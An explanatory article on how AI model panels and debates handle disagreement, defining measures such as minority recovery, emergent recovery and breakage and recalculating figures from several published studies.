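# When AI Ensembles Outvote the Right Answer: Measuring Minority and Emergent Recovery

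## How a correct answer gets outvoted

Three language models receive the same multiple-choice question. One answers C, which is correct, and the other two answer A. The software that combines their answers reports the most common one, so the user sees A.

A panel, or ensemble, is a set of models that answer the same question, and each member is an agent. The agents can be models from different companies, or copies of one model, whose answers vary because the software picks each word partly at random. In round 0, each agent gives its independent first answer, before it has seen any other agent's output. The aggregator then turns the separate answers into a single final one. In the example, A is the initial majority answer, C is the answer of a minority of one, and the aggregator is a simple count.

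Splits like this are common. *V-BReE* (Abyazandi, D’souza and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models separately on 3,001 exam questions, and on 768 of them exactly one model was right. The two wrong models would not outvote the right one on all 768, because they sometimes disagree with each other, which leaves a three-way tie. The paper uses "minority recovery" for cases where a panel overcomes a wrong majority and ends right, and "emergent recovery" for cases where it ends right although every member began wrong.

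### Why people build panels

Voting among AI answers began with copies of a single model. The usual method at the time picked the most likely next word at every step, producing one answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) instead drew 40 answers, each with its own written reasoning, and kept the most frequent. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They explained that different lines of sound reasoning lead to the same correct number, while mistaken ones are less likely to agree on the same wrong number. But if most of the 40 samples make the same mistake, voting selects the wrong answer.

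A year later Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, let the copies read each other's work. In one of their examples, two agents work out how many gems a chest holds. One answers 225 and the other correctly answers 595. The software then shows each agent the other's solution and prompts it for an updated response. The first agent changes its answer to 560, which is also wrong, and one round later to 595.

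Three agents running a ChatGPT model that is now long out of date scored 81.8% on arithmetic after two rounds of debate, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote and 67.0% for a single agent. On grade-school maths, debate scored 85% and the vote 81%, but each figure is uncertain by about 3.5 to 4 points, so the difference could be chance. Both methods are still used, often together, with agents debating and then voting.

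### Vote, discussion, or a model that reads everything

A vote uses only the agents' answers, but its result can depend on the voting rule. Suppose five agents answer C, A, A, B and D, and C is correct. Under plurality, the answer with the most votes wins, so the panel reports A with only two votes. Under a three-of-five rule, no answer has enough votes and the panel abstains. This stricter rule doesn't recover C, but it avoids giving the user a wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes both rules and counts abstentions separately from wrong answers.

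Discussion adds a stage before the decision. *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) describes the standard form, in which each agent first answers alone. In every later round, each agent receives the question and all the responses from the previous round, then answers again. The process stops after a fixed number of rounds or once the agents agree.

An ensemble also needs a rule for what counts as agreement. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared votes taken after a discussion with consensus rules that require more than half, more than two thirds or all of the agents to accept one solution. With small Llama 3 agents, voting scored 13.2 points higher on average across three reasoning tests, though the gap was close to zero on one of them, and consensus scored 2.8 points higher on knowledge tests. A majority can overrule a lone agent that has the right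 answer, but if the rule requires unanimity, that agent can block a wrong answer as long as it keeps its own.

The remaining option is to have another model read all the answers, usually with the reasoning behind them. A judge model picks one of the answers, and a synthesis model writes a new one. Either can side with one agent against two, which a vote cannot do, but it may still be wrong. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports on a model that settled the panel's disagreements by solving each GSM8K problem afresh. The model was correct 34.65% of the time when a minority was right and the majority wrong. It was correct 76.87% of the time when the majority was right, so it also got wrong almost a quarter of the questions that a plain vote would have answered correctly.

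### Two ways for the right minority to lose

Suppose the three agents from the opening example discuss the question for a round or two and then vote. The table shows three ways this can go.

| What happens to the minority | Round 0 | After discussion | Reported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It holds out | C, A, A | C, A, A | A |
| It gives way | C, A, A | A, A, A | A |
| It persuades another agent | C, A, A | C, C, A | C |

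The top two rows show different failures, although the user sees the same wrong A in both and a test that records only final accuracy scores them alike. When an agent holds out, its correct answer is still among the votes, but the count discards it. A panel that votes without discussion can lose a correct minority only in this way. A judge model that reads C, A, A and picks A fails in the same way. When an agent gives way, it drops the right answer before the vote, so no rule for counting the final answers can recover it. The three votes for A are also misleading because they look like strong agreement.

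In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) ran three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through two rounds of debate on 1,754 questions. The models still split two to one on 686 questions at the end, and the lone model was right on 175 of these, so the majority vote threw out a correct answer in about a quarter of the remaining disagreements. The 686 exclude questions on which a correct model switched to the majority during the debate and made the panel unanimous. The lone model also may not have been alone at the start, since one of the other two may have begun with the same answer and then switched.

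An investigator can measure holdouts by comparing the agents' last answers with the answer the aggregator reported. Measuring surrender requires the round 0 answers, which many systems do not keep, and a no-peer control, in which the agent answers a second time without seeing anyone else's answer. Models also change their answers when they are just asked the same question again, and without the control, an investigator would attribute every such change to the group's influence.

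The remedies also differ. When holdouts are outvoted, one can change the aggregator, for instance by letting a judge or a trained classifier overrule the count. When agents give way, a better aggregator helps only if it can also see their first answers. Changing the discussion helps here, whether through fewer rounds, less exposure to the other agents' answers, or different instructions. Du and colleagues noticed that their agents were "relatively 'agreeable'" and suspected that training on human feedback was the reason. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

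### What a vote can promise

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet proved a result that supports majority voting, now called his jury theorem. It applies to a choice between two options, one of them correct. If every voter is right more than half the time and the voters' errors are independent, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as voters are added.

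If three independent voters are each right 70% of the time, all three are right on 34.3% of questions and exactly two are right on 44.1%, so the majority is right on 78.4%. On another 18.9%, one voter is right and the other two outvote it. All three are wrong on the remaining 2.7%. So correct minorities lose regularly even when every condition of the theorem holds. Voting still helps, because the majority outvotes a wrong voter more than twice as often as a right one.

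Models that share training data do not vote independently, even when they are called separately and have no contact with each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence each other can still be influenced by a common cause, such as the same misleading witness, which makes their errors coincide. For language models, the common cause is the text they learned from. Estornell and Liu argue that a misconception one model picked up in training is likely to be present in others, so adding models does little to reduce its effect.

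The requirement that voters be right more than half the time can also fail, and this failure is harder to notice. A model that is right on 70% of a whole test may be right on only 30% of its trick questions. On those questions, three such voters with independent errors reach a correct majority 21.6% of the time, less often than a single voter is right. A good overall score therefore does not show that voting helps on the questions where help is most needed.

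### Why an agent gives way

Condorcet's theorem has nothing to say about voters who change their minds after hearing each other. For that, Estornell and Liu treat discussion as a kind of statistical updating. Behind each answer they assume an underlying idea of what the question is about, written θ. With x for the question and z₁ to zₙ for the n responses in the last round, the weight that an agent gives to an idea is, in simplified form,

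$$P(\theta \mid x, z_1,\dots,z_n) \;\propto\; P(\theta \mid x)\,\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta)$$

The first factor is the weight the agent would give the idea before reading any responses. Each response it reads multiplies that weight, up or down. Suppose the agent favours the idea behind C over the idea behind A by three to one, and each response is twice as likely under the idea it supports as under the other. If the agent reads one C (its own) and two A's, the odds for C are 3 × 2 ÷ 4, or 1.5 to one, and it stays with C. In a panel of five with four A's, the odds fall to 3 × 2 ÷ 16, or 0.375 to one, and it moves to A.

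None of the four responses needs to contain a good argument for this to happen. The multiplication also treats them as four separate pieces of evidence, even if all four repeat the same mistake from shared training data. Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar responses grows, the idea they share comes to determine the next answer completely. Their result applies to very large groups and assumes that what an agent reads affects its answer only through the idea it infers. A panel of three is far from that limit, so the theorem makes drift towards the majority plausible but does not establish how strong it will be in a given system.

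Much of the vocabulary for this drift comes from social psychology. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) reports experiments in which college students said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one of the students in each group were working with the experimenter, and they gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. The 123 real subjects erred on 36.8% of those trials, while people who judged the lines alone erred on less than 1%. About a quarter of the subjects never went along with the group. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports that subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and that further opponents hardly raised the rate. Having one ally who answered truthfully cut subjects' errors to a quarter.

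Some of Asch's subjects decided that the others must be right, and some went along so as not to spoil the results. In 1955 Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, called the first motive informational influence, which means accepting what another person says as evidence about reality, and the second normative influence, which means conforming to what others expect. They also found that in face-to-face groups, students who wrote down their own judgement before hearing the others made fewer than three socially influenced errors on average, against about seven for those who did not.

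The two kinds of influence are hard to tell apart in a language model, because an agent that found a real flaw in its reasoning and an agent that merely copied its neighbours both change their answer from C to A. A model also probably has nothing like a wish to fit in. It is therefore safer to define conformity in panels by observable behaviour, as a switch to a peer's answer that would not have happened if the agent had simply been asked again.

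The social psychologist Serge Moscovici studied how a minority can also unsettle a majority, and sometimes win it over, by keeping consistently to its position. The term "minority truth", which He and colleagues use for an outvoted correct answer, draws on his work, and one of the signals they extract from a debate is whether the minority kept its position in every round. But persistence alone is weak evidence that the minority is right, since in their data the lone model at the end of the debate was wrong about three times out of four.

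If three agents all give the same wrong answer A in round 0, group pressure cannot be the reason, because none of them has seen the others' answers. They more likely learned the same mistake. People now loosely apply the term "groupthink" to any panel of models that agrees on something false, but the term, which the psychologist Irving Janis popularized in the 1970s, refers to close-knit groups in which the wish for agreement crowds out a proper look at the alternatives.

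## Minority recovery, emergent recovery and their opposites

To classify a question, an investigator needs the correct answer, the agents' independent first answers and the panel's final answer. The first answers determine the row in the table below, and the final answer determines the column. Each letter is the number of questions in its cell, and N is the total number in the test.

| How the panel began | Ended right | Ended wrong |
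|---|---|---|
| **Majority right:** the initial majority gave the correct answer | preserved (a) | breakage (b) |
| **Minority right:** at least one agent was right, the initial majority was wrong | minority recovery (c) | suppression (d) |
| **None right:** every first answer was wrong | emergent recovery (e) | shared failure (f) |
| **No majority:** at least one agent was right, but two or more answers tied for the lead | tie won (g) | tie lost (h) |

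The initial majority is the leading answer, even when fewer than half the agents gave it. The earlier example of C, A, A, B and D, with C correct, is therefore a minority-correct case.

Some questions seem to fit two rows. If three agents answer A, B and D, and all three are wrong, there is also no leading answer. Such a question belongs with the none-correct cases, because no way of choosing among the first answers could have produced the right one. The bottom row is only for questions on which at least one agent was right and two or more answers tied for the most votes.

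Three rates come straight from the table:

$$\text{minority recovery rate}=\frac{c}{c+d}\qquad \text{emergent recovery rate}=\frac{e}{e+f}\qquad \text{breakage rate}=\frac{b}{a+b}$$

Each rate is conditional on how the panel began, so each has its own denominator. The minority recovery rate means little without the breakage rate, because a panel of three that always reported the least popular answer would recover every minority-correct case but get every question wrong that exactly two agents had answered correctly.

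Three further figures describe the test as a whole:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{a+c+e+g}{N}\qquad \text{oracle ceiling}=\frac{N-e-f}{N}\qquad \text{net gain}=\frac{c+e-b}{N}$$

The oracle ceiling is the score a panel would get by choosing the right answer whenever any member initially gave it. A panel can in principle beat this ceiling, but only through emergent recoveries, which are impossible for a vote or a judge that must pick one of the first answers. Net gain is the number of times the panel rightly overruled its initial majority, minus the number of times it wrongly did so, as a share of all questions. Without ties, it equals the panel's accuracy minus that of a plain vote on the first answers. With ties, the comparison also depends on how the vote breaks them.

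### Five questions, classified

Suppose three agents answer five questions, discuss each one once and then vote. The correct answer is C every time.

| Question | First answers | After discussion | Reported | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C, A | C, A, A | A | breakage |
| 2 | C, A, A | C, C, A | C | minority recovery |
| 3 | C, A, A | A, A, A | A | suppression |
| 4 | A, A, B | C, C, B | C | emergent recovery |
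| 5 | C, A, B | C, C, B | C | tie won |

On question 1 a majority of the panel starts with the right answer, C, but the second agent abandons it and the vote goes to A. On question 2 only one agent starts out right, and it persuades one of the others. On question 3 the only agent that starts out right abandons its answer. On question 4 all three agents start out wrong, and two of them switch to C during the discussion. On question 5 the agents start with three different answers, and C then gains a second vote.

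The minority recovery rate is 1/2, because the panel got question 2 right and question 3 wrong. The breakage rate and the emergent recovery rate are both 1/1, or 100%, which shows why it helps to print the counts next to the percentages. A vote on the first answers would have been right on question 1, wrong on questions 2 to 4, and tied on question 5. Leaving the tie aside, the net gain is (1 + 1 − 1)/5, or 20 percentage points.

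### One name, several quantities

Published studies draw these lines in different places, often under the same names.

Abyazandi and colleagues would count question 5, a tie, as a minority recovery. They describe their measure as the panel siding with the one correct model "rather than the incorrect majority", but their 469 minority recoveries include every question on which exactly one of the three models was right and the panel ended right, whether or not the two wrong models agreed with each other. Including ties could raise the recovery rate, because no majority supports a wrong answer, or lower it, because a question that draws three different answers is probably harder.

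Kankariya and Arık (2026), in *PoTRE*, leave such questions out. Their system runs a single model on each question through four different reasoning procedures, then calls the model again to read the four results and settle on an answer. They measure recovery on "minority tasks", where a wrong answer outvotes the right one by three to one, or by two to one with the fourth vote going to another answer. They exclude questions with four different answers and report them separately. Their definition also excludes two-two splits, since an even split between only two answers requires an even number of agents.

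A second difference is whether a study separates minority-correct from none-correct cases at all. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, sort debates among three, five or seven agents into four classes:

- **Recovered:** the initial majority was wrong and the final answer is right.
- **Failed recovery:** the initial majority was wrong and the final answer is wrong too.
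- **Preserved:** the initial majority was right and so is the final answer.
- **Corrupted:** the initial majority was right and the final answer is wrong.

"Corrupted" matches breakage, but "recovered" combines questions 2 and 4, so a reader can't tell whether any agent had the right answer at the start. The definitions don't mention ties, but the four shares add up to 100%, so any debates that began in a tie must be counted among them.

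Pitre and colleagues do track correct minorities, through two extra counts that overlap with the four classes. Individual rescue means a correct minority was present and the panel ended right despite a wrong initial majority. Individual suppression means the group overrode a correct minority and ended wrong. Dividing rescues by rescues plus suppressions would not give a valid minority recovery rate, because some suppressions did not start from a wrong majority. On their ethics questions, individual suppression covers 28.75% of debates and failed recovery only 26.25%. If every suppressed minority had faced a wrong initial majority, suppression would be a part of failed recovery and could not be larger. Some of these debates must therefore have begun another way, perhaps in a tie.

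It also matters when a study looks for the split. He and colleagues look for it only after the debate. Of the five invented questions, four would still show a two-to-one split at that point. Only question 1, which began with a right majority, would have a right minority. Question 2 would count as having a right majority, and question 3 would be left out because the panel became unanimous. This choice suits their purpose, which was to learn when to overrule the vote that closes a debate, but their share of right minorities is not comparable with a share taken from first answers.

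Abyazandi and colleagues used yet another starting point: the results of a separate test in which each model ran alone. In their panel, each model works on the previous model's answer, so most models never answer independently there. Using the separate test works if a model would answer the same way twice; otherwise, some of the apparent recoveries are just differences between two runs.

Applied to the five invented questions, the definitions give these results:

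| Measure | Questions that qualify | Questions that count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority recovery rate, c/(c + d) | 2, 3 | 2 | 1/2 |
| "Minority recovery" in Abyazandi and colleagues | 2, 3, 5 | 2, 5 | 2/3 |
| "Recovery rate" in Kankariya and Arık | 2, 3 | 2 | 1/2 |
| "Recovered" in Pitre and colleagues | all five | 2, 4 | 2/5, or 3/5 if the tie on question 5 passes for a wrong majority |
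| "Minority truth" in He and colleagues | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 1 | 1/4 |

### Moves by single agents

All these measures classify questions. Other measures count what individual agents do from one round to the next, and these rates are easy to mistake for group outcomes. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a controller that decides which peers each agent can read. To check whether the controller protected correct minorities, they defined a harmful conformity rate (HCR) and a beneficial correction rate (BCR).

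Write y* for the correct answer to a question, yᵢᵗ for the answer of agent i in round t, and mᵗ for the most common answer in that round. The sign # counts the cases, over all questions, agents and rounds, in which the conditions in braces hold. In a slightly shortened form, the two rates are

$$\text{HCR}=\frac{\#\{\,y_i^t=y^*,\; m^t\neq y^*,\; y_i^{t+1}=m^t\,\}}{\#\{\,y_i^t=y^*,\; m^t\neq y^*\,\}}$$

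$$\text{BCR}=\frac{\#\{\,y_i^t\neq y^*,\; m^t=y^*,\; y_i^{t+1}=m^t\,\}}{\#\{\,y_i^t\neq y^*,\; m^t=y^*\,\}}$$

HCR covers rounds with a wrong majority and is the share of right agents that adopt the majority's answer in the next round. BCR covers rounds with a right majority and is the share of wrong agents that do so. Both exclude the last round, because no round follows it, and any round in which two or more answers tie for the lead.

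On the invented questions, HCR is 1/2 because the lone right agent kept its answer on question 2 but changed it on question 3. BCR is 0/1 because the wrong agent on question 1 kept its answer. Both formulas count only agents that start the round in the minority, so neither rate includes the moves that decided questions 1 and 2. On question 1, an agent left a right majority to join a wrong minority, and on question 2, an agent left a wrong majority to join a right minority.

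A panel can therefore have an HCR of zero and still suppress every correct minority, because a vote can discard the answer of an agent that holds out. An agent that abandons C for some third answer also helps keep HCR low, even though it has lost the right answer.

The rates pool all rounds, so they describe a single step of the debate. Suppose a right minority agent has a 20% chance of giving way at each of two steps, and the majority stays wrong throughout. HCR is then 20%, but 36% of these agents have given way by the end. Wu and colleagues call such a move conformity, but their formula does not include a control without peers.

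### Missing answers and splits with nobody right

Agents don't always give an answer. In Pitre and colleagues' study, 46.3% of debates contained at least one reply recorded as UNKNOWN. About half of the UNKNOWN replies contained reasoning but no final answer, and more than a third were blank.

How missing answers are counted can move a question from one category to another. Suppose two agents return nothing and the third correctly answers C. If missing answers don't count as votes, C wins one to zero and the majority is right. If they count as votes for UNKNOWN, UNKNOWN wins two to one and the question becomes a minority-correct case. The first method makes more sense, since the two agents that returned nothing have not agreed on an answer. Questions that no agent answered need their own category, because calling them none-correct would count missing answers as wrong ones.

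Dropping questions with missing answers is simpler, but it changes the sample. Kankariya and Arık left 36 of 2,500 questions out of one analysis because at least one of their four procedures had produced no result. One of the four is designed to abstain when its built-in critic rejects every draft, so the dropped questions are probably harder than the rest.

Answers that the software can't read are harder to score, because the agent may well have been right. In the tests by Abyazandi and colleagues, mathematical notation often broke the required output format, and the error rate reached 15.5% in engineering. If the software marks a correct first answer wrong because of a stray backslash, and the panel later gives the same answer in readable form, the result looks like an emergent recovery. Investigators can avoid this by repairing the output or asking the agent again before scoring the first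 round.

The panel may also give no final answer, for instance when the rule requires three of five votes and no answer gets them. The outcome table then needs a third column for these abstentions, because counting them as "ended wrong" would hide the difference between giving the user a wrong answer and reporting that the panel has none.

Then there are splits in which neither side is right. Two agents answer A, one answers B, and the correct answer is C. In the outcome table this is a none-correct case. He and colleagues have no place for it, because they treat every two-to-one split as a contest between a right minority and a right majority. The three measures they use for a method that sometimes overrules the vote are

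$$\text{net gain}=\frac{CF-WF}{N}\qquad \text{flip precision}=\frac{CF}{CF+WF}\qquad \text{recovery rate}=\frac{CF}{N_{MT}}$$

where CF is the number of correct flips, WF the number of wrong flips, and N_MT the number of splits with a right minority. A flip means that the method reports the minority's answer instead of the majority's.

When they test the rule of always siding with the minority, they record 175 correct flips and count the other 511 splits as wrong flips. That is accurate only if the majority was right in all 511, but on questions with four or five options, both sides can be wrong. A flip then replaces one wrong answer with another, and counting it as a wrong flip makes overruling the majority look more harmful than it is. It is safer to count such flips separately and leave them out of WF.

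### What to divide by

The choice of denominator changes the published figure more than any other choice. With one of their models, Kankariya and Arık recovered 58 of 140 minority tasks. They report this as a recovery rate of 41.43% and also as a "net accuracy gain" of 2.32%, which is 58 divided by all 2,500 questions. Both divisions are correct, but the word "net" is misleading because they don't subtract the questions on which the system overruled a correct majority. For another model, DeepSeek V3.2, the same column lists 46 recoveries as a gain of 2.13%, which is only correct if the denominator is 2,158 questions instead of 2,500.

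Pitre and colleagues also report their four classes as shares of all debates. Their 20.73% for "recovered" corresponds to about 34% of the debates that began with a wrong majority.

Abyazandi and colleagues report 132 emergent recoveries and give this as 6.8% of the total, but 132 is 4.4% of their 3,001 questions. The 6.8% is correct only as a share of the roughly 1,939 questions that the panel answered correctly in the end. Calculating the emergent recovery rate requires the number of questions that all three models got wrong at the start, which the paper does not report. The models' separate accuracies and the 768 questions that only one model solved put that number between about 280 and 750, depending on how far the models' correct answers overlap. The emergent recovery rate is therefore between about 18% and 47%.

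Each denominator answers a different question:

- **Eligible cases** show how well the panel does when it faces the problem. This is the figure to use for comparing panels.
- **All questions** show how much recovery contributes to overall accuracy. This depends heavily on the test. A panel that recovers 40% of its minority-correct cases gains 2 points on a test where they make up 5% of the questions, and 8 points where they make up 20%.
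- **Correct final answers** show what part of the panel's successes came from recovery. This share can rise because the panel got worse. Had the panel of Abyazandi and colleagues lost 500 of its other right answers, its 132 emergent recoveries would have gone from 6.8% to 9.2%.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* comes closest to a clear layout. It scores questions where the majority is right separately from those where a minority is right, so each rate has the correct denominator. The eight counts from the outcome table are the most useful thing to publish, though, because readers can use them to calculate any rate they need.

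### What chance alone gives

A plain vote on the first answers recovers 0% of minority-correct cases by definition. Beating it there proves very little, because any method that sometimes departs from the majority will do so. A better baseline is picking one agent at random and reporting its answer. This recovers a third of the minority-correct cases when one of three agents is right, and a quarter when one of four is. The recovery rates of Kankariya and Arık, which range from 22% to 41% across four models, look less impressive next to that 25%. However, on questions where two of three agents were right, the random pick reports the wrong answer a third of the time.

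For emergent recovery, the number of options sets the chance level. Suppose a question has k options, one of them correct, and the agents' first answers were all wrong. If they gave d different wrong answers, then k − d options remain that nobody chose, and the correct one is among them. A blind switch to one of these options is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{k-d}$$

With three agents, d can be 1, 2 or 3.

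| Different wrong first answers | Ten options | Five options | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 25% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 33.3% | 50% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 50% | 100% |

On a ten-option question, a random switch to an unused option is thus right 11% to 14% of the time. The chance is far higher on a four-option question, and if the three agents have used up all three wrong options, an agent that switches to the remaining option is certain to be right. Emergent recoveries on four-option tests are therefore weak evidence that a panel reached the answer by reasoning. For open questions with a numerical answer, the chance of a random switch being right is close to zero.

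These percentages apply only when the panel reports an answer that nobody gave at first. In many none-correct cases it will stay with one of the original wrong answers, which proportionally lowers the chance level for the whole emergent recovery rate. For example, if there are 200 none-correct cases with ten options each, the agents began with two different wrong answers in each case, and the panel ends on a new answer in 80 of them, then choosing at random among the other eight options would produce 80 × 1/8 = 10 recoveries, or 5% of the 200 cases. An observed total of 12 would be unremarkable, but 40 would need another explanation. When questions differ in the number of options, the expected number of chance recoveries is the sum of 1/(k − d) over the questions where the panel gave a new answer.

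By this standard, Abyazandi and colleagues' panel did better than blind switching. Its emergent recovery rate was at least about 18%, whereas a panel that switched to a random unused option every time would be expected to recover the right answer 14.3% of the time.

But models do not guess evenly. If a model can rule out five of the ten options, and the agents have already tried two of the other five and been wrong, a guess among the remaining three is right a third of the time. A model may also get a question right on its second attempt because it answers that question correctly some of the time. The formula gives a minimum that an emergent recovery rate has to exceed, but an investigator also needs a no-peer control to find out whether the other agents contributed to the recovery.

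## What accuracy leaves out

A panel's accuracy is a weighted average of the rates defined above, and very different rates can average out to the same score. To see how, take the right final answers in the outcome table, a + c + e + g, and write each count as the size of its row times the rate within that row. For the top row this gives

$$\frac{a}{N}=\frac{a+b}{N}\times\frac{a}{a+b}$$

The first fraction is the share of questions on which the initial majority was right. The second is one minus the breakage rate. The other rows work the same way, and adding them up gives

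$$\text{accuracy}=s_{\text{maj}}(1-B)+s_{\text{min}}M+s_{\text{none}}E+s_{\text{tie}}T$$

The four shares s add up to 1. B is the breakage rate, M is the minority recovery rate, E is the emergent recovery rate, and T is the share of tied questions that end with the right answer. The formula only regroups the counts, so it holds however the panel works. For a plain vote on the first answers, B, M and E are all zero, so accuracy is the share of questions where the majority is right plus the share where a tie is broken correctly.

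### Two systems that both score 70%

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and no vote is tied. The initial majority is right on 700, only a minority is right on 100, and nobody is right on 200. One system takes a plain vote. The other lets the agents discuss first, and has a breakage rate of 5%, a minority recovery rate of 30% and an emergent recovery rate of 2.5%.

| How the panel began | Questions | Right after a plain vote | Right after discussion |
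|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 700 | 700 | 665 |
| Minority right | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| None right | 200 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 700 |

Both systems score 70%, but on 70 questions only one of them is right. The discussion corrected the answers to 35 of these questions and introduced errors in the other 35.

Accuracy is also much more sensitive to breakage than to recovery here, because right majorities are seven times as common as right minorities. Raising the breakage rate from 5% to 10% would lower accuracy by 3.5 points, which is more than the 3 points it would gain if the minority recovery rate rose from 30% to 60%.

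Real panels produce such pairs too. In *Leadership as Coordination Control*, Kwak (2026) ran teams of three agents under rules modelled on theories of human leadership. All the rules started from the same stored first answers. The "transactional" rule checks answers against a standard and stops once two agents agree, while the "situational" rule reopens the discussion when the agents are split. With the model gpt-oss-120b, on a test of choosing the likelier of two explanations, both rules scored 92.3% over 300 runs. The transactional rule never changed the initial majority's answer. The situational rule corrected 3 of the 23 wrong majorities (13%), so it must also have overturned 3 right ones to end on the same score. Three runs in each direction are too few to rank the rules, but accuracy alone would not have shown that they behaved differently.

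Kwak also writes the gain over a vote as a formula. If q is the share of questions on which the initial majority is wrong, and R is the share of those that end right, whether or not any agent had the answer at first, then

$$\text{gain}=qR-(1-q)B$$

The gain is positive only when q exceeds B/(R + B). Across all of Kwak's main tests, the situational rule repaired 14.0% of 1,194 wrong majorities and broke 4.1% of 2,853 right ones. At those rates, it raises accuracy only where the initial majority is wrong on more than about 23% of questions. In the invented example, R is 35/300 and B is 5%, so the threshold is exactly 30%, which is why the two systems tie.

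The same arithmetic can show that published figures are inconsistent. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* reports that, on GSM8K, a judge model was right in 89.6% of majority-correct cases and 6.7% of minority-correct cases. A plain vote after a debate scored 83.5% on the same test. If the judge's two rates covered all questions and ties were rare, it would score about 76%, but the paper reports 83.2%. The most likely explanation is that the two rates cover only questions on which the agents disagreed. A judge can rarely go wrong when all the answers are the same, so leaving out unanimous questions makes its breakage rate look much higher. Comparing breakage rates between studies therefore requires checking whether each rate counts unanimous questions.

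### When a user should care

Accuracy is enough to compare systems if every mistake is equally serious, future questions resemble the test, and nobody depends on any particular answer. In that case, the user should choose the cheaper of two equally accurate systems. In practice, at least one of these conditions often doesn't hold.

A different mix of questions changes the shares in the formula, and so can separate two systems with the same accuracy. Suppose the two invented systems, which tied on the original test, keep their rates but move to an easier set of 1,000 questions. The majority is right on 900 of them, a minority is right on 30, and nobody is right on 70. The vote scores 90% and the discussion 86.6%. On a harder set, split 400, 250 and 350, the vote scores 40% and the discussion 46.4%.

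Even that calculation is optimistic, because the rates can change. On questions about social norms, the initial majority was wrong more than half the time, so both panels had many errors to repair. Kwak found that the situational rule repaired 28% of wrong majorities with Llama 4 Scout but only 4% with Gemma 4 31B.

Some errors also do more harm than others. A company that replaces a vote with a discussion may find that 35 requests it used to handle correctly now fail. Its customers will notice those more than the 35 that newly succeed, particularly if they had already learned to check the hard ones. A single model's average accuracy can also stay the same while its accuracy on some questions falls. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of exam questions. GPT-4.1's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option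 exam, did not change. But on the tenth of questions that suffered most, its accuracy fell by almost 20 points after a correction for sampling noise, and gains on other questions offset the loss. Zhang and colleagues point out that one changed answer may trigger an irreversible action or affect a chain of later decisions. The affected questions also differed from model to model, so a user can't pick out the risky ones in advance by reading them.

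Changing the wording of a question has a comparable effect. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) graded 13 models on several wordings of each question. For GPT-3.5, an old model, using the most common grade across wordings instead of the grade for the original wording raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by only half a point, yet the two grades differed on 16.5% of the questions. Faghih and colleagues therefore measure how often right answers become wrong separately from how often wrong answers become right, and panels should be measured the same way.

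Looking beyond the total can also help a developer improve a system. In the invented example, the discussion leaves 300 wrong answers. Better handling of disagreement could fix the 35 broken questions and the 70 suppressed ones, but it would probably do little for the other 195, for which the panel needs better or different models.

### The best member as a yardstick

A panel that beats a plain vote may still be worse than its strongest member alone. This comparison matters most when the members are unequal, because a vote counts a weak model's answer as much as a strong one's.

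The rule "always follow the best member" can be scored in the outcome table like any other aggregator. It recovers a minority-correct case whenever the best member is right, breaks a majority-correct case whenever the best member is wrong, and never produces an emergent recovery. An investigator should pick the best member on a separate set of questions, because picking it on the test itself favours whichever model scored well there by chance.

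In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four different models discuss 100 questions from each of five tests for four rounds and then vote.

| Accuracy | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 86.0% | 76.0% | 51.0% | 28.0% | 63.0% |
| Best member | 86.5% | 78.0% | 52.0% | 29.0% | 73.5% |
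| Oracle ceiling | 91.8% | 88.8% | 62.3% | 47.5% | 79.0% |

The team scored below its best member on all five tests. On four of them the gap is two points or less, which could easily be chance with 100 questions. Only the 10.5-point gap on MATH-500 looks substantial.

The paper's summary gives much larger losses, of up to 41.1%, because it compares the team with the oracle ceiling, where the "best member" can change from question to question. On Humanity's Last Exam, the team fell 19.5 points short of a ceiling of 47.5%, a relative loss of 41.1%, and one point short of the best single model. Both comparisons are useful, but only the one with the best single model describes a choice that a user can make, since nobody knows beforehand which model will be right on a given question. Pappu and colleagues advise practitioners to compare a team with its best individual member.

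### A published result, recalculated

The study by Abyazandi and colleagues at the University of Guelph suits these checks because it publishes detailed tables. Their system, V-BReE, has three members: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave it 3,001 MMLU-Pro questions, about 250 from each of twelve subjects.

The models take turns. Each one receives the question, the options and the previous model's explanation. It scores that explanation out of 100, rewrites it and picks an option. It does not see which option the previous model picked, what scores anyone gave, or which model wrote the text. This blinding is meant to stop models from agreeing just to agree.

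The blinding is only partial. The paper's sample prompt includes an explanation that a surface area "slightly decreases", which is also one of the ten answer options, so the next model can work out the previous answer without being shown its letter. The prompt doesn't show how many models support that answer, so the design does remove the pressure to agree with a majority.

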